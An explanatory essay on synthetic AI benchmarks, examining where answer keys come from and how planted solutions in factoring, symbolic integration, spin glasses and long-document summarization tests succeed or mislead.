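# Synthetic Benchmarks for Tasks That People Cannot Judge, and the Limits of Model-Generated Answer Keys

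## Answer keys and the tasks people cannot judge

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers give to many AI models to compare them. In a synthetic benchmark, a program or a language model produces the questions, the answers or both. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences in machine learning and language processing, and found that 31.2% of them included material generated by language models.

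Generated questions are cheap to produce. Defenders of synthetic benchmarks also make the more ambitious claim that these benchmarks can measure performance on tasks whose results no person could check, because whoever makes a question can know its answer without having to find it. Whether they are right depends a great deal on where the answers come from.

### What a score measures

A benchmark consists of items, an answer key and a scoring rule. An item is one question or task, with whatever a scorer needs to mark a response to it. The answer key, which researchers also call the ground truth, is the set of recorded answers that the benchmark treats as correct. The scoring rule is the procedure for comparing a response with the key. Bean and colleagues use the example of GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. Each problem is an item, the key holds a short answer for each, and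 the scoring rule is exact match, which means the model's answer must equal the recorded one. Of the benchmarks Bean and colleagues reviewed, 81.3% used exact matching for at least part of the scoring.

The usual score is an average, which Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, sets out formally. In the simplest case there are $N$ items, and $R_i$ is 1 if the scoring rule accepts the model's response to item $i$ and 0 if it does not. The score is then

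$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R_i .$$

A benchmark score measures agreement with the answer key, which is useful only if the key is right. If 5 of 100 recorded answers are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 95, while a model that repeats those five errors and makes no others scores 100. If the whole key were wrong, the score would not measure correctness at all.

Even when the answer key is correct, the scoring rule can fail. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) examined the first 100 GSM8K questions as they run in HELM, a widely used evaluation suite, and found that about 30 were invalid. Only about one of those had a wrong recorded answer and one more was ambiguous; the automatic grading was at fault in the rest. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) audited five benchmarks for agents that operate a computer and found that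 15.3% of the failures it checked were not real failures. In most of these cases the scorer had rejected acceptable work, and in the rest the task was impossible in the environment provided.

### The oracle problem

Software testers ran into this difficulty decades ago. After running a program on some input, a tester needs a way to tell whether the output is right. Testers call any such procedure a test oracle. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, traces the term to work by William Howden in 1978.

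In 1982 the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker pointed out, in *On Testing Non-testable Programs*, that testers often have no oracle. She called a program non-testable if no oracle exists for it, or if one exists in theory but working out the correct output is too difficult in practice. Some of her examples were programs that people write because they do not know the answer. Others produce too much output for anyone to check. Her remedies included writing a second program independently and comparing the two outputs, and testing on simplified inputs whose correct outputs the tester knows. The weakness of simplified inputs is that complicated ones are the most likely to expose a fault.

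Barr and colleagues call an oracle sound if everything it accepts is right, and complete if it accepts everything that is right. The scorers that rejected acceptable work from computer-use agents were incomplete. A wrong entry in an answer key usually makes the scorer both accept a false answer and reject the true one. Benchmark builders use the term "ground truth" for whatever their key contains. Barr and colleagues reserve it for an imaginary oracle that always gives the right answer, which they say nobody can know except in the most trivial cases.

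### Why a task is hard to judge

A task is hard to judge when competent people cannot tell, in the time available, whether a result is right. This can happen for different reasons.

Some tasks are impractical for people to judge because there is too much to read. According to Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), early tests of long inputs filled a model's entire input with data, often partly synthetic, and had the model process it. Counting how many of ten thousand invoices were paid late, for example, would take no special skill, but nobody would read them all to mark one response.

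In other cases the problem itself is too hard for people. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) gives the example of chess programs. Anyone can see who won a game, so people can measure a program's strength over many games. But they cannot tell whether a particular move by a superhuman program was the right one.

Lack of time is a separate obstacle. Mathematicians may be able to follow each step of a 50-page proof but not have the weeks needed to certify all of it. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a proof of that length to illustrate that people can often check one alleged error even when they can't confirm the whole proof.

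Expertise can also be too scarce. Marro and colleagues drew the questions for their own experiment from 44 areas of mathematics. They recruited adjudicators with master's degrees or doctorates in mathematics or computer science, but still had to let them skip questions outside their competence. The adjudicators ruled only on narrow claims of error, 186 in total including preliminary work, and the labeling took about 90 person-hours.

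Finally, there may be no agreed fact to check an answer against. Fluri and colleagues discuss bail decisions. If a judge keeps a suspect in jail, nobody can observe whether that suspect would have reoffended, and people also disagree about what a fair decision is. Forecasts are a milder case because the outcome eventually becomes known.

This last problem limits what synthetic benchmarks can do. Length, difficulty, cost and scarce expertise make it hard to find an answer that exists, so someone who already has the answer can avoid them. But someone who labels a bail decision "correct" is recording an opinion, no matter how cleverly they built the question.

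### Solving, checking and constructing

Solving an item, checking a proposed answer and constructing the item are different tasks, and almost any combination of them can be easy or hard. Someone may therefore be able to construct an item that nobody can solve.

Multiplying two large primes and asking for the factors makes a problem that may take an enormous amount of computing to solve, though making it and checking a proposed answer each take only one multiplication. Counting the late invoices in a set of ten thousand is also easy to construct, because the program that writes the invoices can set the number of late ones at 412 beforehand. But a person given the invoices and that number must read as much to check the answer as to find it. Items like this, which are easy to construct but hard to check, matter most for hard-to-judge tasks. Epoch AI has collected open mathematical problems with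 the reverse property, where nobody knows a solution to build the item around but a program can evaluate one.

Experiments with language models show similar gaps between answering questions and judging answers. Marro and colleagues had eight models answer each other's questions and criticize each other's answers, then treated the judgments of a stronger model, GPT-5.4, as correct. The share of correct answers ranged from 16% for the weakest model to 99% for the strongest. The eight models' verdicts on each other's answers agreed with GPT-5.4's 88% to 96% of the time. Both sets of figures depend on GPT-5.4's judgments of what was correct.

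Checking becomes easier still when the checker has information that the solver lacks. Zhou, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Graders should cheat*, gave language models extra material for grading, such as reference solutions, marking guidelines or descriptions of images. On Vibe-Eval, a set of 269 questions about images, models with this material tracked the average human verdict better than individual human graders did, and the reference answers helped most. People who graded with the same material improved too. However, human experts wrote those reference answers, and anyone who trusts a grader that relies on a reference must also trust whoever wrote it.

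### Constructed and model-asserted answers

So where the key comes from matters more than how able the grader is. A constructed answer is one the maker knows because they built the item from it or around it, like the 412 late invoices. A model-asserted answer is in the key because a language model gave it.

You can tell the two kinds of answer apart by what would make them false. The recorded answer about the invoices would be false if the program that generated them had a bug, or if the question's wording didn't match what the program counted. A model-asserted answer is false if the model is simply mistaken, which happens often enough that people build benchmarks to measure it.

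Many real benchmarks are close to the border between tasks that people can judge and tasks that they cannot. *AutoBencher* (Li, Kaiyom and colleagues, 2024) addresses two problems with letting a model write questions and answers unaided: the answers may be false, and the questions can be no harder than the model itself can handle. It gives the generator, the model that writes the items, something that the tested models do not see. For history, economics and science, the generator wrote questions and answers from a set of Wikipedia articles, and the tested models received only the questions. For mathematics, the generator wrote each question together with Python code, and the code's output went into the key.

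It looks as if the maker here knows the answer in advance, but I would hesitate to call the article-based answers constructed.

 

The answer key records the facts that the generator extracted from an existing article. Reading is easier than recalling, so there are fewer errors, but each answer still depends on the model. Crowd workers who checked a sample judged about 5% of the answers wrong, with 3% in mathematics and economics, 6.7% in history and 7.2% in science. For the mathematics items, the computer guarantees the arithmetic, but whether the code computes what the question asks depends on the generator alone.

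Pairing a question with a source document does not guarantee that the document supports the answer in the key. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026) describes an Icelandic item that pairs an article about the philosopher Salvör Nordal with a question about which married couple had a son named Sigurjón Nordal. The article mentions no Sigurjón, but the key gives Salvör's parents as the answer.

Other document-based benchmarks do much better. *OKBench* (2025) generates questions from news articles. Human reviewers found 92% of 200 questions clear, and every answer they sampled matched its article. This review checked the answers only against the articles, so if a reporter got the story wrong, the key is wrong too.

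*MMEnterprise-Bench* (2026) comes closer to construction. Its makers plan a series of events in a company and check that the records fit the plan, so the underlying facts are true by stipulation. A record can still garble an event, and a question can still have a second defensible answer. A language model screens for such faults, and three annotators who could not see its decisions rejected none of 50 items that it had accepted, which is still compatible with a true error rate of several percent. Benchmarks like these seem best classified part by part. The planned event is constructed, but the claim that a particular question has a particular answer is model-asserted wherever its only support is a model's judgment.

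### The post-comprehension regime and the case for synthetic items

All this would matter less if people could go on writing hard questions and reliable keys themselves. Models already exceed human performance on so many benchmarks that, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), some researchers worry about running out of difficult tasks. Marro and colleagues call the end point of this trend the post-comprehension regime, in which the usual ways of benchmarking can no longer measure significant improvement in the best models. They list four conditions, any one of which is enough:

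- **A1.** People cannot reliably write questions that test the best models.
- **A2.** Ground truth is unavailable. A model may propose a reference answer, but people have no practical way to verify it.
- **A3.** People cannot feasibly evaluate an answer as a whole.
- **A4.** Difficulty labels lose their meaning, because people cannot tell a truly hard question from an ambiguous or badly posed one.

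For A1, they point to FrontierMath, a set of a few hundred problems that reportedly took research mathematicians months to write. They report that the best model solved 31.3% of the hardest tier in December 2025. By May 2026, Epoch AI was calling the usual design for reasoning benchmarks obsolete. That design uses text-only tasks that are easy to grade and that human experts can do in several hours.

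Marro and colleagues conclude that evaluators must learn to do without trusted keys, and they propose to accept an answer until a critic demonstrates a specific error in it. They give generated items short shrift: procedural generation, they write, works only in domains with formal specifications and scales poorly to open-ended reasoning. A defender of synthetic benchmarks can reply that A2 overlooks a possibility. It supposes that a key must come from somebody who solved the item or verified a solution, and the maker of the invoices did neither. Spelled out, the defender's argument has four premises:

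1. People can make items whose answers the maker knows, even though nobody could find or check those answers from the item alone.
2. The recorded answers are right often enough for the comparison that the benchmark is meant to support.
3. Evaluators can establish this without judging every item directly.
4. Success on such items is evidence of success on the real task.

If all four hold, a synthetic benchmark can measure performance on tasks that people cannot judge.

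The invoices show that premise 1 is sometimes true. The dispute is over how far it applies beyond counting and other well-defined problems. Whether premise 2 holds depends on what the key is used for. If 3% of the key's answers are wrong, a 20-point gap between two models is still reliable, but a one-point gap may not be.

Premise 3 initially looks circular. Li and colleagues could estimate their error rate because ordinary people could check the answers, which people cannot do on the tasks at issue. With constructed answers, an evaluator can avoid this problem by inspecting the program that made the items rather than the items themselves, but model-asserted answers have no such program.

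Premise 4 is different because even a perfect key would not establish it. Burden argues that people evaluate a system to predict how it will behave in use. He borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "chmess", a game that differs from chess in just a few rules, and compares much of AI development to training for chmess and then claiming skill at chess. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity* explains that more items and tighter error bars only sharpen the estimate of performance on the benchmark's own kind of question, which is of no use if that performance does not generalize. The objection applies to every kind of benchmark, and Bean and colleagues found that fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. When makers of synthetic benchmarks control more of an item's setting, they can be surer of its key, but the setting can also differ more from the one in which people will use the model.

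## Generating the answer before the question

The first premise of the defender's argument is that people can make items whose answers they know, even though nobody could find or check those answers from the item alone. The best examples come from mathematics and physics, where a maker can often choose the answer first and derive the question from it. This works whenever that derivation is much easier than working from the question to the answer. Researchers who train models on mathematics call the method backward generation, and physicists call the result a planted solution.

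### Multiplying two primes

The product of the primes 89 and 97 is 8,633. Most people can work that out in a minute or two, but finding the two primes from 8,633 takes longer. A computer can easily multiply two primes of more than a hundred digits each, but finding them from their product may take thousands of years of processor time.

Cryptographers have tested this in public since 1991, when RSA Security, a company founded by the inventors of the RSA encryption system, published a list of such products and offered cash prizes for factoring them. The company kept the primes secret, but as Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* explains, nobody needs them to judge an entry. Anyone can check a proposed factor by dividing the published number by it.

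In 2020 a team factored RSA-250, a 250-digit number. This took about 2,700 core-years, according to Schneier on Security's *RSA-250 Factored* (2020), where a core-year is the work one processor core does in a year. That record lasted until 3 September 2026, when Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, announced that he had factored RSA-260, which has 260 digits, or 862 bits (Cook, 2026, *New RSA number factored*). Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored the 896-bit RSA-896 with the company's model Claude, using idle graphics processors, according to *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026).

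*RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives both factors of the number RSA-896. They end in 919 and 489, and 919 × 489 = 449,391, so their product must end in 391, as RSA-896 does. Matching the last three digits proves very little, but a computer can do the whole multiplication instantly.

The company fixed the answer to RSA-260 in 1991, and 35 years of progress have made that answer easier to find without changing it. Factoring is still getting easier. In November 2026, *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that AI agents working with cryptographers had found a cheaper way to factor 1,024-bit numbers. A benchmark maker can respond by choosing longer primes. The monitoring site *Is RSA broken?* estimates that a 2,048-bit number is about 35 billion times harder to factor than RSA-896 by the standard method.

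Factoring therefore strongly supports half of the premise. Solvers cannot find the answer, but anyone can check a proposed answer, so a benchmark of factoring problems hardly needs an answer key.

### Differentiating to make an integral

The integral of a function $f$ is a function $F$ whose derivative is $f$. Differentiation follows fixed rules that always work, but integration does not. Some simple functions, such as $\exp(x^2)$, have no integral that can be written with the usual functions, and the full description of the best-known integration algorithm is more than 100 pages long.

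Lample and Charton (2019), in *Deep Learning for Symbolic Mathematics*, used this difference to produce problems with known solutions. They generated a random $F$, differentiated it to get $f$, and recorded $F$ as the answer to the question "what is the integral of $f$?" Suppose the maker chooses

$$F(x) = \arcsin(4x^4 - 14x^3 + x^2).$$

Differentiating, and multiplying out the square under the root, gives

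$$f(x) = \frac{16x^3 - 42x^2 + 2x}{\sqrt{-16x^8 + 112x^7 - 204x^6 + 28x^5 - x^4 + 1}}.$$

Making this problem requires only school calculus, but Mathematica and Matlab, two leading commercial programs for symbolic mathematics, both failed to find the integral.

The obvious alternative is forward generation, which picks a random $f$, has a program integrate it, and discards the functions on which the program fails. The resulting key contains only problems that the program can already solve. Lample and Charton used the free program SymPy for this, and it could solve only 30% of their backward-generated problems. On a sample of 500 such problems, Mathematica solved 84.0% with 30 seconds for each, Maple 67.4% and Matlab 65.2%. A small neural network they trained on backward-generated examples solved 99.6%. The network could propose 50 candidates per problem and succeeded if any of them was right,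 which is reasonable because differentiating a candidate checks it quickly and reliably.

A maker can therefore write questions that the best available programs cannot solve and still be sure of the answers. As with factoring, though, the answers are easy to check.

### Planting the lowest-energy state

Spin glasses come closer to what the premise demands. They are models of disordered magnets, and researchers also use them to test optimization methods. Each of $n$ variables, called spins, is either $+1$ or $-1$. A number $J_{ij}$ couples some pairs of spins: a positive coupling favors equal spins and a negative one favors opposite spins. The task is to find the arrangement $s$ with the lowest energy

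$$H(s) = -\sum_{(i,j)} J_{ij}\, s_i s_j .$$

The couplings usually conflict, so no arrangement satisfies all of them. No known method efficiently finds the lowest-energy arrangement for every spin glass. Checking a proposed answer is also hard. Its energy is easy to compute, but it is hard to show that none of the other $2^n - 1$ arrangements has a lower one.

In *Computational hardness of spin-glass problems with tile-planted solutions*, Perera, Hamze and colleagues (2019) build the problem from small pieces whose solutions they know. They color a square grid like a chessboard and treat each dark square as a tile with a spin at every corner. Neighboring tiles share corners, but every coupling belongs to exactly one tile. They choose the couplings so that the lowest-energy states of every tile include those with all four spins equal.

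One of the tiles has three couplings of $+2$ and one of $-1$. If all four spins are equal, its energy is $-5$. Any arrangement that satisfies the $-1$ coupling must violate at least one of the others, so its energy is no lower than $-3$.

The energy of the whole grid is the sum of the energies of its tiles. Write $H_C$ for the energy of tile $C$, $s^*$ for the planted state and $s$ for any other state. No tile can go below its energy at $s^*$, so

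$$H(s) = \sum_C H_C(s) \;\ge\; \sum_C H_C(s^*) = H(s^*).$$

This proves that the planted state is lowest, for a grid of any size. At this point the answer is still "all spins equal", which is easy to guess, so the maker picks a random target arrangement and, for each spin that is $-1$ in it, flips the sign of every coupling attached to that spin. The energies stay the same, but the lowest state is now the target. Perera and colleagues can produce hundreds of moderately large problems in seconds.

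Someone who knows the tiles can confirm the answer by trying the 16 possible arrangements of each one, but someone who doesn't may have no practical way to confirm it. The maker's knowledge of how the problem was put together now supplies a proof that is not obvious from the finished question. A chessboard pattern is easy to guess, so a benchmark that relied on keeping the tiles secret would need a less regular division.

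A planted state may share the lowest energy with other states. For instance, a tile whose four couplings are equally strong has four lowest-energy states, not counting their mirror images. A scorer should therefore compare energies rather than arrangements, or it will reject correct answers. Hahn, Pelofske and Djidjev (2023), in *Posiform Planting*, point out that many planting methods do not guarantee a single lowest-energy state. Their own method starts with a chosen string of zeros and ones and adds random constraints that it satisfies, until no other string satisfies them all. They then turn the constraints into an optimization problem with a single best answer. The weakness is that these are 2-SAT constraints, which computers can solve in linear time, so a solver who recovered them from the finished problem could easily find the answer.

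### When the question gives away the answer

Being sure of the answer does not make the question a good one. One danger is that traces of the answer survive in the question. Alfarano, Charton and Hayat (2024), in *Global Lyapunov functions*, illustrate this with a polynomial that has the roots 3, 5 and 7:

$$P(X) = 2(X^2+1)(X-3)(X-5)(X-7).$$

Anyone can read the roots off this line. Multiplying it out gives

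$$P(X) = 2X^5 - 30X^4 + 144X^3 - 240X^2 + 142X - 210,$$

which they describe as offering no clues. That is slightly too strong, since any integer root has to divide 210, which leaves just 32 candidates. But testing divisors would work on a polynomial from any source. A shortcut seems to count as leakage when it works only because of how the maker produced the item.

The integral from Lample and Charton's collection has the same weakness. Mathematica solved it after they rewrote the expression under the root as $1 - (4x^4 - 14x^3 + x^2)^2$, which shows most of the answer.

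The example of 8,633 was also a poor item, because its two factors are too close together. The first square above it is $93^2 = 8{,}649$, which is larger by 16, or $4^2$, so the factors are $93 - 4$ and $93 + 4$. The same trick undermines a much-publicized claim that a quantum computer had factored a 2,048-bit number. *First Successful Factorization of RSA-2048 by Quantum Computer?* explains that the researchers had used almost identical primes, in one case with $p = q + 6$. Then $pq + 9 = (q+3)^2$, and taking one square root gives both primes. Blake (2026) describes another weak family, in which one of the primes is close to a number of the form $c(a/b)^n$. Given the right $a$ and $b$, his algorithm finds the factors quickly, though it poses no threat to ordinary RSA numbers. All of these items have correct keys, but their difficulty depends on how the maker picks the primes.

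Leakage is less easy to spot when the construction is more complicated. Alfarano and colleagues worked on the stability of dynamical systems, which are sets of equations $\dot{x} = f(x)$ that describe how quantities change over time. A system is stable around an equilibrium if it stays close whenever it starts close enough. One way to prove this is to find a Lyapunov function $V$, which behaves like height in a bowl. It is zero at the equilibrium, positive everywhere else, and grows without limit in every direction, and the system never moves uphill:

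$$\nabla V(x) \cdot f(x) \le 0 .$$

Here $\nabla V$, the gradient, points in the direction in which $V$ rises fastest. Nobody has a general method for finding such a function. Alfarano and colleagues instead chose $V$ first and then built a system to match. The easiest choice would be $f = -\nabla V$, so that the system always runs straight downhill, but then recovering $V$ is only an integration problem. They multiplied each component of $-\nabla V$ by a random square $h_i^2$ and added a random vector $\varphi$ at right angles to $\nabla V$. The condition still holds, because

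$$\nabla V \cdot f = -\sum_i h_i^2 \left(\frac{\partial V}{\partial x_i}\right)^2 + \nabla V \cdot \varphi \le 0,$$

where the last term is zero.

The trouble came from $\varphi$. The textbook method for finding vectors at right angles to $\nabla V$ also scales them to length one, which leaves factors of $1/\lVert\nabla V\rVert$ throughout the equations. A model could learn to recover $V$ from these factors without learning anything about stability. Alfarano and colleagues dropped the scaling and simplified the equations until such patterns disappeared. They found this shortcut by thinking about their own procedure, but a maker may not think of every shortcut a model might learn.

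They did have a way to check for shortcuts they had missed. A model trained on their backward-generated polynomial systems found a valid function for practically all new systems of the same kind. On systems generated forward, where a conventional solver had supplied the functions, it succeeded 73% of the time. The researchers argue that the model would have scored close to zero if it had merely learned to undo their procedure. The result rules out that worst case, but we can't tell from it how much of the 27-point drop comes from lost shortcuts and how much from the different character of the systems.

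The Lyapunov work also shows that a benchmark's maker can know answers that are hard to check. As a precaution, Alfarano and colleagues ran two checking programs on functions that were correct by design. Neither found an error, but one could not confirm or reject 17.4% of the functions within ten minutes, or 5.9% within an hour.

### How sampling answers changes the questions

Choosing answers at random produces a skewed selection of questions. For example, a calculus exercise might ask for the integral of $x^3 \sin x$. That integral contains 15 operations, and a program that writes random formulas will almost never produce it. Backward generation therefore yields many long questions with short answers and few short questions with long answers. In Lample and Charton's data, backward-generated questions averaged 70 symbols and their answers 21, while forward-generated questions averaged 19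 symbols and their answers 50.

They measured how much this matters by training networks on one kind of problem and testing them on another. They also used a third method, based on integration by parts, which combines integrals already in the collection into new ones, giving short questions with longer answers. The table shows the percentage of problems solved with 50 candidate answers allowed per problem.

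| Training problems | Forward test | Backward test | By-parts test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 96.2 | 17.2 | 88.9 |
| Backward | 27.5 | 99.7 | 59.2 |
| Backward and by parts | 56.1 | 99.7 | 99.5 |
| All three | 94.3 | 99.7 | 99.7 |

The network trained only on backward-generated problems solved 99.7% of the backward test and 27.5% of the forward test. Lample and Charton attribute the gap to the network having learned that integration tends to shorten expressions, which is true of its training problems but not of the forward ones. The network failed on functions as simple as $x^5 \sin x$.

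Every answer in the backward test's key was correct, but someone who saw only that test would have badly misjudged the network. The last three rows show a worse problem for a benchmark maker, because three networks get the same score on the backward test but score anywhere from 27.5% to 94.3% on the forward test. These figures also affect how to interpret the victory over Mathematica, since Lample and Charton used backward-generated problems for that comparison. They had trained their network on such problems, whereas Mathematica's developers had no reason to favor them. The forward test is not neutral either, because it contains only functions that SymPy can integrate.

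A few added training examples can change such scores greatly. Alfarano and colleagues' model initially solved 35% of a forward-generated test on a related, slightly easier problem, and 89% after they added 300 examples of that problem to a million training examples. So a score on items from one generator partly reflects how familiar the tested model is with the kind of items that generator produces.

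The same pattern appears in recent work. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *FISolver*, generated systems of equations from first integrals, which are quantities that stay constant as a system evolves, like the energy of a frictionless pendulum. For two variables $x$ and $y$ they choose the conserved quantity $V$ and one of the equations, and algebra supplies the other. With $V = x^2 + y^2$ and $\dot{x} = y$, for example, $V$ stays constant only if

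$$2x\dot{x} + 2y\dot{y} = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \dot{y} = -x .$$

On a hard test set made this way, their model found a conserved quantity for 62.2% of the systems, while Mathematica found one for 23.3%. But the conserved quantities in the model's training data had at most six operators, and the model did poorly on systems from a specialized solver. Those systems' conserved quantities often had dozens of operators.

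To fix this, they sampled better answers. They trained a language model on about 2,000 of the solver's conserved quantities to propose similar ones, then derived equations from its proposals as before. A model trained on this new data reached 28.4% on the solver's systems, and 35.4% after they mixed in some of the solver's own examples. The gain is modest. Although a language model proposed the answers, they are still constructed rather than model-asserted, because the algebra produces a system in which each proposed formula is conserved. The method does not rely on the language model to identify what is conserved in an existing system.

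### Planted problems can be easier than natural ones

Even without leaks, a problem built around its answer may lack whatever makes natural problems hard. Perera and colleagues review earlier ways of planting solutions in spin glasses and report that two of them produced easier problems than other standard benchmarks for a wide range of solvers. A third method, which stitches solved patches together, produced easier problems than random ones of similar size. Their own method builds problems from tiles, and changing the mix of tile types adjusts the difficulty over a wide range.

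There is reason to expect any method of planting to lose some difficulty, because the record of how a problem was built, such as a list of tiles, is a short proof that the answer is right. Complexity theorists generally doubt that every spin glass has a short proof of its lowest energy. If they are right, planting can produce only the ones that have such a proof. These problems may still be extremely hard, as factoring shows, but the maker cannot assume they are as hard as the rest.

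Difficulty also depends on which solvers are tested. D-Wave sells quantum annealers, machines that use quantum effects to search for low-energy states. Its researchers tested one with more than 2,000 quantum bits on spin-glass problems designed for the purpose, and it performed well against several common search methods. In *The pitfalls of planar spin-glass benchmarks*, Mandrà, Katzgraber and Thomas (2017) noticed that the design forced each group of eight quantum bits to act as a single variable. This reduced the problem to a flat grid that can be drawn without crossing lines, and an exact, efficient algorithm for such grids already existed. The annealer was fast on small grids, but its running time grew exponentially with grid size. Mandrà and colleagues estimated that the exact algorithm would be about a thousand times faster at twice the largest size the chip could handle.

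Exploiting the flat grid could be considered cheating, since the annealer was not given that information. Mandrà and colleagues reply that a simple routine for finding the groups, combined with the exact algorithm, would still scale exponentially better than the annealer, though without guaranteeing the exact answer. They recommend building problems on networks that are not flat. Perera and colleagues, whose paper shares an author with theirs, nevertheless tested their tiles on a flat grid. They acknowledge that special algorithms can solve problems on a flat grid efficiently, but defend the choice by noting that these problems remain difficult for methods that ignore the special structure, and that the approach also works in three dimensions.

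That defense is weaker for a benchmark of language models. A model that can write and run code may recognize the flat grid and look up the right algorithm. Its score would then show that it can recognize a type of problem, which is useful, but not that it can solve hard optimization problems in general.

### From formulas to words

In all of these examples, the question is a formula or a list of numbers, and ordinary mathematics connects it to the answer, but most tasks that people care about are described in words. In *Auto-Formulating Dynamic Programming Problems with Large Language Models*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried to extend backward generation to word problems about planning over time, such as how much stock a warehouse should order each month. They wanted training data, but a benchmark maker would face the same difficulties.

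They began with 91 textbook problems, each with a program that solves it. They changed the numbers in a program, ran it to get a new answer, and asked the language model GPT-4o to write a new story around the program. The answer is as reliable as the program, but it may not fit the story, because small differences in GPT-4o's wording can change the question. In one of their examples, a warehouse has an "end-of-period capacity" of three units. Since customers buy at least one unit in every period, the warehouse can start a period with four. If a writer shortened the phrase to "capacity", the recorded answer might no longer be correct.

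They therefore had GPT-4o solve each new story and kept the story if the answer matched the program's output. When it didn't match, GPT-4o compared its attempt with the original program and tried again, up to six times, which recovered about a fifth of the initial failures. This screening probably catches many badly worded stories. It can also discard good but difficult ones, since GPT-4o solved only about half of a separate set of textbook problems even with worked examples. A match is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a flawed story can pass if GPT-4o misreads it in the same way it miswrote it.

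This method also limited variety, because every story GPT-4o wrote had the mathematical structure of one of the 91 originals. To get new structures, Zhou and colleagues had to accept less reliable answers and go back to forward generation, in which GPT-4o writes the problem first and then solves it.

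## Planting known facts and known errors in realistic material

When Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o write a story around a program, one shortened phrase could make the recorded answer wrong. The danger is greater in a longer text, because checking the answer means reading all of it. A benchmark's maker can avoid this by breaking the answer into pieces that people can check one at a time. Few people could judge a summary of a hundred documents, but almost anyone can tell whether a single page mentions a particular study technique. If the maker decides beforehand which page will mention what, the record of those decisions serves as the answer key for the whole task.

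The simplest test of this kind is the needle in a haystack, which Gregory Kamradt introduced in 2023. The tester hides one sentence in a long document and asks the model for it. The answer key is hard to get wrong, but several models had nearly perfect scores by 2024, and finding one sentence is a small part of what people want from long-document models. *HELM Long Context* (Mai and Attia, 2025) describes an extension called RULER, whose 13 tasks also include following a chain of links through a text and combining information from many places.

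### Summary of a Haystack

*Summary of a Haystack* (Laban, Fabbri and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to summarizing. Researchers often grade a summary by comparing it with a reference summary, but writing a good reference takes a lot of work when the writer must first read 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words). The comparison can also be unreliable. In one earlier study of news summaries, the best automatic measure of coverage had a correlation of only 0.37 with human judgment.

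Laban and colleagues write the facts before the documents. They start from a topic, such as three students discussing an upcoming exam. A language model proposes subtopics, such as managing stress, and then several "insights" for each subtopic, which are specific statements that usually include a number, a date or a name. In one insight, a student suggests a five-minute break after every 25 minutes of studying and mentions the Pomodoro technique.

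For each document, a model receives a random set of insights and writes about 750 words that include all of them. Every insight appears in at least five of a haystack's 100 documents. A haystack has about 93,000 tokens and 62 insights on average. The benchmark contains ten haystacks, half of them conversations and half news articles, with 92 queries in total.

Each query covers one subtopic, for example what the students say about managing stress. The tested model answers in bullet points and cites the documents that support each one. The prompt sets the number of bullet points equal to the number of insights, so a model cannot raise its score by listing everything it reads.

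Suppose the subtopic has $m$ insights. The coverage $c_i$ is 1 if the summary fully conveys insight $i$, ½ if it does so partly and 0 if it doesn't. Let $D_i$ be the set of documents that contain the insight and $C_i$ the set that the matching bullet point cites. The citation score combines precision, the share of cited documents that belong there, with recall, the share of the right documents that the summary cites:

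$$F_i = \frac{2\,|C_i \cap D_i|}{|C_i| + |D_i|}, \qquad \text{joint score} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} c_i F_i .$$

In one example, five documents contain the Pomodoro insight. The summary conveys it fully but cites two documents, one of them correctly, so $F = 2/7$, or 0.29. It partly conveys a second insight, about a meditation app, and cites it better, with $F = 8/11$, or 0.73. It misses a third insight. Coverage is 50 out of 100, but the joint score is about 22.

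All this assumes that each insight appears in every document on its list and in no others. A model can leave out an insight when writing a document, or include one that belongs elsewhere. For the news articles, GPT-4o checked for both faults, and a model rewrote the document up to five times to remove them. Laban and colleagues inspected the remaining discrepancies and found mostly paraphrases and partial details. Each new chapter of a conversation introduced a single insight and was added only if GPT-4o could identify that insight in it. Laban and colleagues still expect leftover errors to make a perfect score unattainable.

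The plan for a haystack is therefore constructed, but the claim that the documents follow it is largely model-asserted. This is better than asking GPT-4o for a reference summary because the questions left to the model are much smaller. With 62 insights and 100 documents, a haystack involves 6,200 questions of the form "does this page make this statement?", and a person can answer any of them in a few minutes. Answering a few hundred would give a fair idea of how often GPT-4o was wrong.

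To estimate human performance, two annotators wrote ten summaries, spending up to two hours on each. They saw only the documents relevant to the query, about 15,000 tokens instead of 100,000, which Laban and colleagues call the oracle setting. The table compares the annotators with three of the best models of 2024 in the same setting. The last column gives the models' joint scores when they read the whole haystack.

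| | Coverage | Citation | Joint | Joint, whole haystack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 74.5 | 73.9 | 56.1 | not measured |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 67.6 | 64.1 | 44.6 | 37.8 |
| GPT-4o | 76.6 | 54.6 | 43.4 | 11.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 81.4 | 50.7 | 42.5 | 18.0 |

These models are long out of date, but their results are still instructive. Two of them covered more insights than the people did but scored lower on citations. Laban and colleagues considered the full task impractical for people, so nobody attempted it. The answer key can still be used to score a summary of the whole haystack, as defenders of synthetic benchmarks hope.

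Planting also makes some experiments easy. Moving the relevant documents to the end of the haystack raised GPT-4o's joint score from 11.4 to 24.1, while Gemini 1.5 Pro did best with them at the beginning. The correct answer stayed the same, so the differences in score had to come from the models.

However, a program cannot decide whether a bullet point conveys an insight, so Laban and colleagues had GPT-4o do this. Its coverage grades had a correlation of about 0.72 with human grades, compared with 0.77 between two people. GPT-4o also graded too generously, by roughly 5 points on average and nearly 10 for its own summaries. Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro overrated GPT-4o's summaries by about as much, which suggests that the larger error was not favoritism. A program scores the citations, but only after GPT-4o has matched bullet points to insights.

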